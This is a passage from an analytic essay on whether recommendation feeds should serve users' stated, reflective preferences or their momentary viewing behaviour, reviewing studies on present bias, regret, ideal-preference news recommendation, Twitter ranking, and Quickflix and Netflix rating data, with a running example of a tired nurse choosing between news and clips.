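In the snack experiment, about 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance switched to an unhealthy snack on the day. Only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen don't attribute every switch to an empathy gap. Among people who had just eaten both when they chose fruit and when it arrived, 62 percent switched. They could have judged what they would want from their appetite when they chose. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire is, but they demand self-control of their future selves that they don't demand of themselves today.

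Economists call the underlying tendency present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate it with a virtue and a vice, here called fruit and chocolate. Fruit is worth 25 immediately and 200 later, chocolate is worth 100 immediately and 100 later, and delayed rewards count for half. For a snack right now, fruit scores 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate scores 100 + 50 = 150. For a snack next week, both rewards are delayed, so fruit scores 112.5 and chocolate scores 100. Someone with these values would order fruit for next week and eat chocolate today without having mispredicted anything.

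The two explanations have different implications for surveys. If the nurse asks for news at noon because she can't imagine being tired, the platform would get a better answer by asking her in the evening, when she is tired. If she knows exactly how she will feel and wants to hold her evening self to a higher standard, even when tired she will ask for news for next week and clips for tonight.

A bias can also make an answer predict behaviour better. Among people who had just eaten when their snack arrived, those who had been hungry when choosing ahead gave slightly more accurate forecasts. Of this group, 42 percent had said they would take an unhealthy snack and 82 percent did, compared with 26 and 70 percent of those who had been satisfied both times. Hunger had biased the first group's forecasts toward unhealthy snacks, and their later choices moved the same way. A platform that judged its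 surveys by how well they predicted viewing might end up preferring answers with an extra error.

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, found the same tendency with films. People made real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, either all at once or one at a time. They chose more highbrow films when choosing all at once, since they would not see most of them until later. A second experiment used lottery tickets, some of which paid out instantly while others entered a later draw. Again, people choosing all at once took more of the tickets with the delayed reward. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) took the idea for their DVD rental study, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, from the film experiment.

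But Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman also predicted, and found, that people choose more variety when they make several choices at once. Read and van Leeuwen mention earlier research in which people who chose snacks in advance expected to want more variety than they turned out to want. If the nurse puts two comedies and a documentary on her list on Sunday, she may have included the documentary because a third comedy seemed like too many. If so, skipping it later would not be evidence of weak will or of a failure to imagine being tired. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman ask which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. Their experiments can't answer that because they compare two sets of choices and have no independent measure of what was good for anyone.

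### When reflection is too strict

People in these studies usually made the more virtuous choice when they chose ahead of time, but Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) argue that the more virtuous choice is not necessarily the better one. On their account, choosing chocolate over fruit is a failure of self-control only if it violates the person's own long-term goals and she expects to regret it. Read and van Leeuwen recorded what the office workers chose but not what they regretted, so we don't know how many of the 70 switches were failures of self-control in this sense.

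What people regret may depend on when they are asked. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz argue that people regret indulgence soon afterwards but regret self-denial more as the years pass. Guilt about indulging fades, while the sense of having missed out persists and often grows. They call excessive farsightedness "hyperopia".

In one scenario, Keinan and Kivetz asked 124 students who felt more regret, a person who had eaten chocolate cake for dessert or one who had eaten fruit salad. Depending on the version, the dessert had been one day, one year or five years earlier. Travellers at a train station judged similar pairs, such as a person who had worked and a person who had gone to a celebration, either the day before or twenty years before. The researchers report that the longer ago the choice was, the more likely people were to say that the virtuous person felt the greater regret.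 They found the same pattern when they asked people about their own choices between work and pleasure. Thinking about distant regrets also made people more likely to choose an indulgence when making a real decision.

This complicates the use of hindsight, even though the nurse has the advantage of having already seen the clips. She may feel guilty at breakfast about watching them, but in ten years she may wish she had spent fewer evenings keeping informed. If a platform asks the next morning whether her time was well spent, the guilt will have had little time to fade. She may also misremember the evening. Read and van Leeuwen point out that people reconstruct their past desires partly from their present ones, so once rested, she could forget how much she had needed a rest.

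Planning can favour indulgence too. Keinan and Kivetz describe earlier work in which people chose luxury rewards over cash of equal or greater value because they expected to spend the cash on necessities. People committed to an indulgence while it was distant and backed out when it became imminent, the reverse of what happened with the fruit. If the nurse plans an evening of clips and then can't stop herself from checking the news, her reflective preference is for the clips.

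The evidence on regret only partly applies to feeds. Keinan and Kivetz accept that smokers and compulsive shoppers have good reason to regret what they did. Their explanation also relies partly on chances that don't come again, such as a dream holiday, and few people will regret in twenty years the renovation clips they didn't watch. A more plausible worry is that each evening of self-denial seems harmless but a year of them leaves no room for pleasure. But this reasoning can support either side, because lost sleep also does little harm on one night and a lot over a hundred.

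People can also enjoy an activity less because they disapprove of it. *Leisure and meaning in life* (Iso-Ahola and Baumeister, 2023) discusses research in which prompting people to think of leisure as wasteful made them enjoy it less. People who already held that belief were less happy and reported more depression, anxiety and stress, though this correlation doesn't show which came first. If the nurse says an hour of clips did her no good, that may be partly because she spent the hour thinking she shouldn't be watching. A survey that keeps asking her whether her leisure was worthwhile could make it less worthwhile.

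Iso-Ahola and Baumeister also report that people who mentally detach from work in their free time are more satisfied with their lives and show fewer signs of strain. That is a reason to take the nurse's hour on the sofa seriously, but it is weaker support for filling the hour with video, since they also note that people rate watching television among the least satisfying things they do in a day.

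Whether viewing conflicts with something else seems to matter more than how much people view. In *The reciprocal relationships between social media self-control failure, mindfulness and wellbeing*, Du, Kerkhof and van Koningsbruggen (2021) count social media use as a failure of self-control only when it conflicts with another important goal. They explicitly exclude using it willingly for entertainment after work. They surveyed 594 daily users, mostly in the United Kingdom, up to three times at four-month intervals. Users who reported more failures also reported less vitality. Life satisfaction predicted later drops in failures, so some people may lose control of their viewing because they are already unhappy.

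Du and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of studies of adolescents, which found that well-being had no significant association with overall social media use but a negative association with poor control over that use. A viewing log doesn't record which goals, if any, a person was neglecting. To learn whether the nurse's clips were a temptation or a rest, a platform would have to ask her what she had meant to be doing.

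### Limits that people keep

Projection bias is also a reason to distrust any control that is easy to set and hard to undo, so a binding limit is not necessarily better evidence of what users want than a reflective answer, which can come from guilt or a failure of imagination. Loewenstein and colleagues model a shopper who has many chances to buy something she can't return. Her enthusiasm varies from day to day, and she overestimates how long today's enthusiasm will last. A single day of great enthusiasm is enough to make her buy, so she tends to end up with things that are not worth their price to her.

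The nurse could lock clips out of her feed in the same way. Suppose the lock is worth −1 to her on an average day, because she loses more pleasure than she gains in sleep, but 4 on the morning after a bad night. With an α of 0.6, she predicts on such a morning that the lock will be worth −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2 a day, and she sets it. If she has one such morning a month, she will set the lock within a month, whatever she thinks on the other days. Loewenstein and colleagues see American cooling-off laws, which let consumers cancel some purchases within a few days, as protection against this kind of mistake.

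The people who kept their binding limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment had run into them on many evenings by the final weeks. If they had set the limits because, when calm, they misjudged what they would want when tired, they would probably have learned this and loosened or dropped them. Guilt is harder to rule out, and so is later regret, since 12 weeks is short compared with the years over which Keinan and Kivetz expect regret about self-denial to build up.

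The 16 percent cut in screen time also means that participants kept most of their use. Du and colleagues cite research suggesting that failures of self-control may account for 35 percent of the time people spend on social media. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that people are dissatisfied with a minority of their use and content with the rest. We cannot tell from either figure what should fill the remaining time. A nurse who limits herself to an hour a night, for example, may want to spend all of it watching clips.

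### Which state should decide

The experiments on empathy gaps show that people's choices for a later time depend on how they feel when they choose. To say that the nurse's answer on a rested morning is mistaken, we also need a standard to judge it by. In their model, Loewenstein and colleagues define the true value of something as its value to a person in the state she is in when she experiences it. By that standard, clips worth 7 to the nurse on a tired evening are better for her than a report worth 2, so her morning answer is wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues use the opposite standard in their two-self model, counting only what the reflective self wants. The snack and film experiments can't show which standard is right, because the same choices could leave people better off under one and worse off under the other.

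Even the first standard does not always favor what the nurse wants when she is tired in the evening, because Loewenstein and colleagues add up a person's utility over her whole life. Suppose the clips keep her up and lower her utility by 6 the next day, whereas she turns off the report after ten minutes and sleeps. The clips are then worth 1 in total and the report is worth 2. The report she asked for that morning was better for her, even though she was wrong about what she would want in the evening. A platform that discarded her answer because it failed to predict her viewing would have lost good advice about what to recommend.

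A medical example raises the same question with much more at stake. In a study cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42 percent of people who had cancer. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that healthy people don't appreciate how precious a day becomes when death is near. But the percentages also fit the view that fear leads patients to accept treatment they would do better to refuse. Living wills let the healthy self decide because the patient may be unable to, but that reason doesn't apply to the nurse, who is able to choose a video at midnight.

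A platform could avoid part of the problem by asking the nurse after late shifts what she wants after late shifts, and on free Sundays what she wants on Sundays, and using each set of answers only for its own occasions. This would not help when what she chooses in one state harms her in the other, as when midnight viewing ruins the next morning. The platform could then ask for her agreement in both states. Making her confirm the off switch after a night's sleep lets her veto when rested what she chose when tired. A more even-handed design would also have her confirm, when tired, a request for more news that she made when rested, before it became hard to undo. If she agreed both times, the platform could act on her request with some confidence. If she didn't, it would know that she did want different things in the two states, but it would still have to choose a default.

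## Experiments that recommended what people say they want

Experiments can test more directly whether a feed built on reflective preferences would serve people worse than one built on clicks, which biased survey answers and mistaken predictions don't prove. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that recommended news articles to some people based on what they said they wanted and to others based on what attracted them, then compared the results.

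### Recommending the article people would ideally read

Khambatta and colleagues first needed a way to predict ideal preferences. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them to answer two questions about each on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" Participants also said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers set aside ten articles with large gaps between actual and ideal ratings, then trained models to predict a person's ratings of those ten from their read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

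In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave read-now and save-for-later answers about the 42 posts. Each was randomly assigned to receive one of three recommendations from the ten articles: the one the models predicted they would most actually want, the one the models predicted they would most ideally want, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

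The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For everyone else, the actual and ideal conditions were the same. Apart from the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
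| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Were likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

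Khambatta and colleagues registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten held. The one that failed was that people who got the actual-preference article would be more likely to read similar articles in future.

This is better evidence for reflective ranking than a survey of what people want to see, because participants gave their final verdicts after reading the article. On average, people who got the ideal-preference article enjoyed it less but felt better off. If the nurse reacted the same way, she would enjoy the long news report less than a renovation clip but be gladder afterwards that she had watched it.

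### What one compulsory article can show

The first row shows how people chose between the recommended article and a random one from the set of ten, so 60 percent of those offered their predicted ideal article preferred a random one. Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article regardless, so that the later ratings would not come only from willing readers. They found that a person's choice made no difference to any of the significant results.

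Compulsory reading makes the two groups comparable, but in a real feed people get nothing from an article they scroll past. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose the bottom of the seven-point scale means no benefit, and people who decline an article get none. The ideal-preference article then yields 0.40 × (3.91 − 1) = 1.16 points of feeling better off per person, and the actual-preference article yields 0.52 × (3.20 − 1) = 1.14. On time well spent, the actual-preference article leads by 1.49 to 1.30. These figures assume that people who chose to read an article would give it the same average rating as everyone else, and they ignore what the others would have done instead. Still, most of the ideal-preference article's advantage could disappear once people are free to refuse it, a problem that Anwar and colleagues designed their recommender to handle.

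People in the experiment may also have given up less enjoyment than they would with a real feed. Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the 448 people in the training study who would have received different articles in the two conditions. The ideal-preference article scored 14.8 points higher than the other on ideal ratings and only 4.4 points lower on actual ratings. So the experiment mostly compared articles that differed more in how much people ideally wanted them than in how much they actually wanted them. If the nurse finds her clips much more tempting than her news reports, she would probably lose more enjoyment by getting the reports instead.

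The difference was small partly because the predictions were imprecise. The article a model ranked first was among a person's own top three at least 55 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for guessing. Khambatta and colleagues expect that a large company, with much more data, would produce larger effects. That seems right for the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

Payment was hypothetical, so the 35-cent difference reflects only what people said they would pay for a service they had used once. Almost half the participants in a pilot study said they would pay nothing for such a service, and the researchers capped answers in the main study at $15 a month. Nobody received a second recommendation, so we can't tell whether people would have kept accepting worthy articles for a month or grown tired of them after a few.

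### Whether the outcome repeats the training label

More fundamentally, the experiment may be partly circular. This is an inference from the design, and Khambatta and colleagues did not test it.

People may tend to say they would ideally read whatever sounds respectable, the same bias that could put the nurse's news report above her clips in a survey. Models trained on those answers would then recommend respectable-sounding articles. If people also tend to say that such articles made them better off, the ideal-preference group will report feeling better off whether or not the articles helped. For example, an article of personal finance tips and one about a celebrity scandal might do readers equal good, worth 3.2 on the scale. If sounding respectable adds 0.7 to the finance article's rating, the ratings would be 3.9 and 3.2, almost exactly the experiment's results.

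One group of people trained the models and another judged the articles. This prevents one person's random errors from appearing on both sides of the comparison, but it doesn't remove a habit of answering that most people share. Some evidence suggests that people had similar ideals. Personalising the recommendation raised ideal ratings by only 3.2 points over giving everyone the most popular ideal article, whereas it raised actual ratings by 6.6 points. People may have agreed about what they ought to read, or they may have sincerely held similar aspirations.

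Two patterns in the results fit the worry about circularity. The ideal-preference group's lead on being better off was 0.69 before anyone had read the article and 0.71 afterwards. Either the articles were as beneficial as people expected from the posts, or people based both answers on the kind of article it was and reading it barely changed them. The lead also shrinks as the questions move away from what is good for the reader, from 0.71 for feeling better off to 0.39 for time well spent and 0.18 for using the service again. Circularity would produce this pattern, but so would a real benefit that has only a weak effect on whether people come back.

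Fewer participants chose the ideal-preference article than the actual-preference article, and participants rated it as less enjoyable. A wish to give respectable answers would have raised both figures, but people were evidently willing to say that a worthy article was dull. These results are therefore the most trustworthy in the experiment, and they favour the actual-preference article.

The answers about paying and returning are less open to objection than the other results that favour the ideal-preference article, because neither question asks whether the article was good for the reader. But people may say they would pay for serious journalism because it sounds good, and both differences are small. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, were 0.012 for paying and 0.028 for returning.

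The "better off" answers still have some value as evidence. If we dismissed every judgment that agrees with people's ideals, nothing they said could count as evidence that serving those ideals was good for them. Tests of engagement-based feeds are at least as circular when a company trains a system to predict clicks and then judges it by clicks.

Someone could test for circularity using Khambatta and colleagues' public data. A new group of people would rate how respectable each of the ten articles sounds. The analysis would then include only participants whose actual-preference and ideal-preference articles were rated about equally respectable. If the ideal-preference article still left them feeling better off, respectability could not be the explanation. Ten articles may provide too few such pairs, in which case a new experiment could choose articles that provide more.

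### Ranking tweets by what readers asked for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-based timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

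Milli and colleagues report that the engagement-based tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). The SD here measures how much answers about the chronological tweets varied.

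Participants nevertheless wanted the engagement-based tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks by engagement, so the conflict between engagement and what people said they wanted was mostly about political content. For other tweets, ranking by engagement seems to have matched their stated preferences at least as well as chronological order did.

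The researchers then constructed a third timeline from the stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and took the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the timeline as a feed. Compared with the engagement-based timeline, it contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

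Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed. A person who has just said that a tweet made her angry is unlikely to ask for more like it, so a timeline of the tweets she asked for will contain fewer that angered her. The news experiment had a similar circularity, but here the same person gave both answers within a few minutes. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge what the tweets expressed and got broadly similar results, but they had no independent check on how the tweets made people feel. They also used each person's answers about the tweets they were ranking, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of those answers.

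The stated-preference timeline was less hostile almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this timeline and the engagement-based one in how readers felt about either side. They warn that ranking by stated preferences might reinforce what people already believe.

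These answers don't look like attempts to seem fair-minded, since someone trying to seem that way would have asked for thoughtful tweets from the other party. The wording of the question may explain the difference from the news experiment. The word "ideally" leads people to think about who they would like to be, while a question about what they want Twitter to show them leads them to think about what they would like to read. A platform could claim to serve stated preferences with either question, but the first might give the nurse more personal finance and the second more politicians she agrees with.

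The small pool of tweets may exaggerate the problem. The algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. In another variant, Milli and colleagues broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. That timeline had far less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. But with only three scores for about twenty tweets, many tweets will tie, so the tie-breaking rule determines much of what people see. The researchers based that rule on their own views about healthy politics, not on anything users had asked for.

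### Tests that lasted longer

As of October 2026, no published field experiment appears to have ranked a working feed by its users' ideal preferences and followed them for weeks. The closest experiments used a different question, ended sooner, or ranked by someone else's standards.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, trained partly on users' answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" Kuaishou asks the question on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users answer less than 2 percent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. In a seven-day test, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent in one part of the service and 0.5 percent in another, and watch time rose by 0.6 and 0.5 percent respectively.

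Li and colleagues distinguish this question from ones about users' values because they want to capture the immediate experience of a video. To check that the answers were valid, they showed that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they did not. This is some evidence that people don't answer carelessly. But advocates of reflective ranking want to use survey answers to correct for behaviour that misleads, and a platform cannot do that if it trusts only the answers that agree with behaviour.

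*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, makes this risk more concrete by comparing three survey questions at Meta. Users in 18 countries were asked whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each question drew about 60,000 to 76,000 responses from a separate sample. A model without survey answers predicted with 78 percent accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent, while adding either of the others made no significant difference. The researchers then used predicted answers about returning to adjust the ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, and users flagged less content.

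This finding bears on the claim by Khambatta and colleagues that companies would gain from serving people's ideal preferences. Their participants said that the ideal-preference article was a better use of their time and that they were slightly more likely to use the service again. At Meta, knowing that someone thought a video was worth her time did not help predict whether she would return. The effect of a single video may be too small to detect, and good recommendations might win people's loyalty over months. The result is also weak evidence about welfare, since habit can bring the nurse back every night to a feed she regrets. But a company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts return will probably not ask whether a video was worth people's time.

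Other researchers have let people describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants completed an interview that encouraged them to reflect, and the researchers built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48 percent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 percent of the time. Another group, which specified its wishes through a structured manual method, was almost evenly split, preferring the new feed 33 percent of the time and the baseline 28 percent. The interview may have helped people work out what they wanted, but it may also have made them more attached to a feed they had helped design. The outcome was again a stated preference.

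To reduce the pressure to look good, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for a fictional person. Their feeds drew on more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and the participants found them more satisfying. Choosing for somebody else may make people less embarrassed about their own tastes, but it may also encourage them to think like responsible editors. The researchers excluded people whose stated and revealed preferences already agreed, so the study can't show how common the conflict is.

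*Compass* (2026) presents a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they scroll through YouTube Shorts. It then simulates engagement with videos that match their answers, so that YouTube's algorithm shifts the feed toward those preferences. This addresses the hot–cold empathy gap, because the nurse would say at midnight what she wants at midnight. But being asked to reflect could itself change her state, and her answer might be closer to her rested view than to what she wanted a moment earlier.

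*Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports the longest test of user requests, a live experiment that ran for several months with adults in the United States and Canada. Users could tell the system in conversation what they wanted to see. Measures of negative experience fell, which the researchers attribute mainly to blocking items that matched interests people had rejected. Buttons with suggested requests raised clicks on the controls by 3.3 percent but did not significantly improve the feed alone. The test supports acting on what users say they dislike. It is less relevant to the nurse because she likes the clips, whereas someone who neither enjoys an item nor approves of it has no conflict between her momentary and reflective preferences.

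In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months, comparing five alternative rankings with a control group. The researchers chose the rankings mainly to reduce political hostility, so the experiment didn't test stated preferences. But one ranking is close to what the nurse asks for. It added news from 95 credible sources, matched to topics each person cared about, until news made up as much as 15 percent of the feed.

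People who received the extra news felt less hostile toward the other party, by 0.044 SD, but reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.068 SD. They did not score significantly better on news knowledge. The nurse might react differently to news that she had requested. But if she asks for it because she wants to be well informed, the knowledge result is some evidence that adding it to her feed won't make her better informed. A survey that showed her a single article could not have tested this, because it could measure only whether she felt she had gained something.

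Across all five rankings, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. These changes are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. The results suggest that a platform can move somewhat away from ranking by engagement without losing much use, but not that ranking by ideals would reduce use as little.

### An outcome measure that favours neither self

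The measures in these experiments tend to favour either the reflective self, when people are asked whether they are better off, or the momentary self, when sessions or minutes are counted. Averaging the two would require a weight that can't be derived from behaviour.

Researchers could require agreement instead. Suppose 1,000 volunteers use two feeds for three months each, in random order. One feed ranks by predicted engagement and the other by predicted ideal preferences, but the volunteers know them only as the blue feed and the green feed. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. A browser extension like theirs would let researchers run the test without a platform's help.

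Afterwards, each volunteer chooses between the feeds several times, sometimes when she is rested and sometimes late in the evening when she is tired. In each state, she makes one choice for the next hour and one for the next month, because people often choose virtuously for later and indulgently for now, whether they are rested or tired. The researchers carry out one of her choices at random and charge her a small amount for that feed, from money they have given her. If she chooses a feed only because the answer sounds good, she could therefore end up paying for a feed she doesn't want.

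A feed counts as better for her only if she chooses it every time. Anyone who switches counts as divided. Here are some invented results, which assume for simplicity that people choose the same feed for the next hour as for the next month:

| Choices | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| Ideal-preference feed every time | 420 |
| Engagement-based feed every time | 250 |
| Ideal-preference feed when rested, engagement-based feed when tired | 280 |
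| Engagement-based feed when rested, ideal-preference feed when tired | 50 |

A researcher who asked only rested people would report that 70 percent preferred the ideal-preference feed, while one who asked only tired people would report 47 percent. Under the agreement rule, the ideal-preference feed is better for 42 percent of people and the engagement-based feed for 25 percent, while 33 percent are divided. With 1,000 volunteers, the margin of error on the 17-point lead would be about 5 points.

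The rule treats the two selves alike, because each can veto a feed but not impose one. It still has some biases. Three months of an engagement-based feed could create a habit that affects later choices, though comparing people who used the feeds in different orders would show how strongly. Volunteers might also recognise the more serious feed despite its neutral name. Some people may want a mixture that neither feed offers, so a third feed that combines the two would be worth including.

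Researchers could not tell from the result which feed to provide for the divided group. They could record sleep, news knowledge and enjoyment during the evening to help explain these people's choices, but adding those measures to the score would bring back the problem of how to weight them.

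## What ratings, watchlists and controls show on working platforms

Platforms have years of records of what people indicated they wanted and what they then watched. These records cover far more people than the experiments on ideal preferences. But nobody controlled the circumstances in which people chose, so a gap between what they asked for and what they watched usually has several plausible explanations.

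### A queue of films

Milkman and colleagues studied four months of 2006 records from Quickflix, then Australia's second-largest online DVD rental company. The records covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers. Customers on the most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at home for as long as they liked. Each customer kept a ranked list of films to rent next, and whenever a customer returned a film, Quickflix posted the highest-ranked one available. The list therefore recorded what customers chose for later, while the order of returns roughly showed what they chose to watch on the night.

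To learn which films people felt they should watch and which they simply wanted to, the researchers paid 145 American volunteers to rate 60 films each on two seven-point scales, "should" (long-term value) and "want" (short-term value). They subtracted the "want" rating from the "should" rating to get each film's score. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films, and a statistical model used genre, age, classification and other details to estimate scores for all 17,258 titles in Quickflix's library. The highest score went to *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about a wartime campaign in Papua New Guinea, and the lowest to *The Story of Ricky*, a violent futuristic horror film.

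Customers kept "should" films only slightly longer. The same customer kept a film about 2 percent longer if it scored one standard deviation higher on the "should" scale. Milkman and colleagues calculate that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

They also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented consecutively, where the first ranked higher on her list and the second was sent out before the first came back. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3 percent of pairs when the first was more of a "should" than the second, and in 11.3 percent when it was more of a "want". Adjusting for the films' lengths and for differences between customers reduced the gap to 1.3 percentage points.

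On the unadjusted figures, about 120 of the 1,478 reversals would not have happened if both kinds of pair had reversed at the lower rate. The rest must have had causes unrelated to how worthy the films were. Milkman and colleagues call their estimate conservative, because some customers had already watched or posted back the first film when the second arrived and so could not reverse the order.

The scores also came from strangers rather than from Quickflix customers, who never said which films they thought they ought to watch. A military historian, for example, might have rented *Kokoda Frontline* for fun. Errors of this kind probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Still, the study shows only that people postponed films that others considered worthy, not that they failed to act on their own second-order desires.

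The delay shrank as customers gained experience. For a customer who had rented one standard deviation more films than average since January, the extra holding time fell from about 2.1 percent to 1.3 percent per step on the scale. Reversals also seemed to decline, but that result was not statistically significant. Customers did not start renting lighter films as they gained experience.

### Why a documentary might sit on the shelf

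Milkman and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to present bias. They asked people who had rented a "should" film first but returned it second why they had done so. Of the 121 who answered, 64.5 percent said the other film had been more appealing at the time, 31.4 percent said they were saving the "should" film for when they were in the mood, and 4.1 percent said they had liked it so much that they kept it longer.

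The second answer suggests that many customers were keeping their options open. A nurse with three films at home might watch a comedy after a late shift and save the documentary for her day off, with no reason to regret the delay. Milkman and colleagues accept that some people may have planned sensibly in this way, while others may have misjudged how often they would be in the right mood, as research on hot–cold empathy gaps would predict. But they argue that if waiting were sensible, customers would have kept doing it, and the delay faded as they gained experience.

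That argument is reasonable but not decisive. Experienced customers may have learned which documentaries suited them, or how often they had an evening free for one. The records give return dates but don't indicate whether anyone watched the film. Customers who ordered documentaries out of aspiration may have learned to give up sooner and return them unopened, which would also have shortened the delay.

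Asking customers afterwards how they felt about the delay would help separate these explanations. Someone who waited for the right evening should be content to have waited, while a procrastinator should wish she had watched the film sooner. Someone who ordered it to support her self-image might be relieved to send it back.

The records give little support to the idea that people don't mean to follow their plans. A documentary took up one of a customer's three places until she returned it, so she gave up more by ordering one than she would by adding a title to a streaming watchlist. Customers kept ordering documentaries anyway, and the average difference between how long they kept worthy films and other films was small, whatever its cause.

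### What Netflix concluded from its stars

Netflix found a similar gap between members' ratings and their viewing. It relied entirely on star ratings when it began personalising recommendations, according to Variety's report of a 2017 press briefing. At one point it had collected more than 10 billion ratings, and over half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. But members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, and watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, said Netflix had made ratings less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes his comparison of a five-star documentary about unrest in Ukraine with a three-star Adam Sandler film.

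Netflix replaced the stars with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that April. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity tripled in tests (a 200 percent increase). What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* quotes a smaller increase from Gibson Biddle, a former Netflix product manager, who said that thumbs collected twice as many ratings as stars. Both accounts report that the simpler question drew more answers, but not that the answers were more accurate.

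Members' star ratings and viewing may differ for reasons other than aspiration in the ratings or weakness in the viewing. In explaining the change, Netflix said many members were confused about what the stars did, because on shopping and review sites a star rating contributes to a public average. A member who gave the Ukraine documentary five stars may have been reviewing it, not asking for more like it. If so, her rating was not a stated preference about what to watch, and her viewing didn't contradict it.

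Even a member who understood the system could rate one kind of film higher and watch another more often without contradicting herself. She might find a war documentary excellent but too demanding for most weeknights, and star ratings gave her no way to say how often she wanted to watch one.

Past viewing may well be better than ratings at predicting what people will play, because it records the same kind of behaviour, but it is not necessarily better at showing whether they were glad they watched.

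Netflix's thumbs buttons didn't solve this problem. Members use a thumbs-up to tell Netflix that they like a title and want similar suggestions, and a thumbs-down to say that they aren't interested and want it to stop suggesting the title. The nurse likes renovation shows but wants fewer of them, so neither button fits.

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender described the same pattern in an online forum discussion. Members say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. Only a small fraction of them rate anything, with stars or thumbs, whereas half of all members had once rated more than 50 titles. The engineer thinks this is because people open an app for an immediate purpose and don't want to spend effort improving it for later. This is one person's account and includes no figures. It also raises the harder question of what a company should conclude when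 it loses customers by serving their stated preferences.

### If serving stated preferences made people cancel

The engineer asked what it would mean if Netflix ranked by what members said they wanted and more of them cancelled. It could mean that their true preference was not to subscribe, but the engineer thought this was unclear.

Netflix would record the nurse's cancellation the same way whatever her reason. She might have exaggerated her interest in documentaries and now have little she wants to watch. She might still want them but find a rival's crime shows more tempting at midnight. The system might have predicted her wishes badly and recommended the wrong documentaries. Or she might have watched the few she cared about, started going to bed earlier, and decided she no longer needed the service, in which case the ranking did what its advocates hoped.

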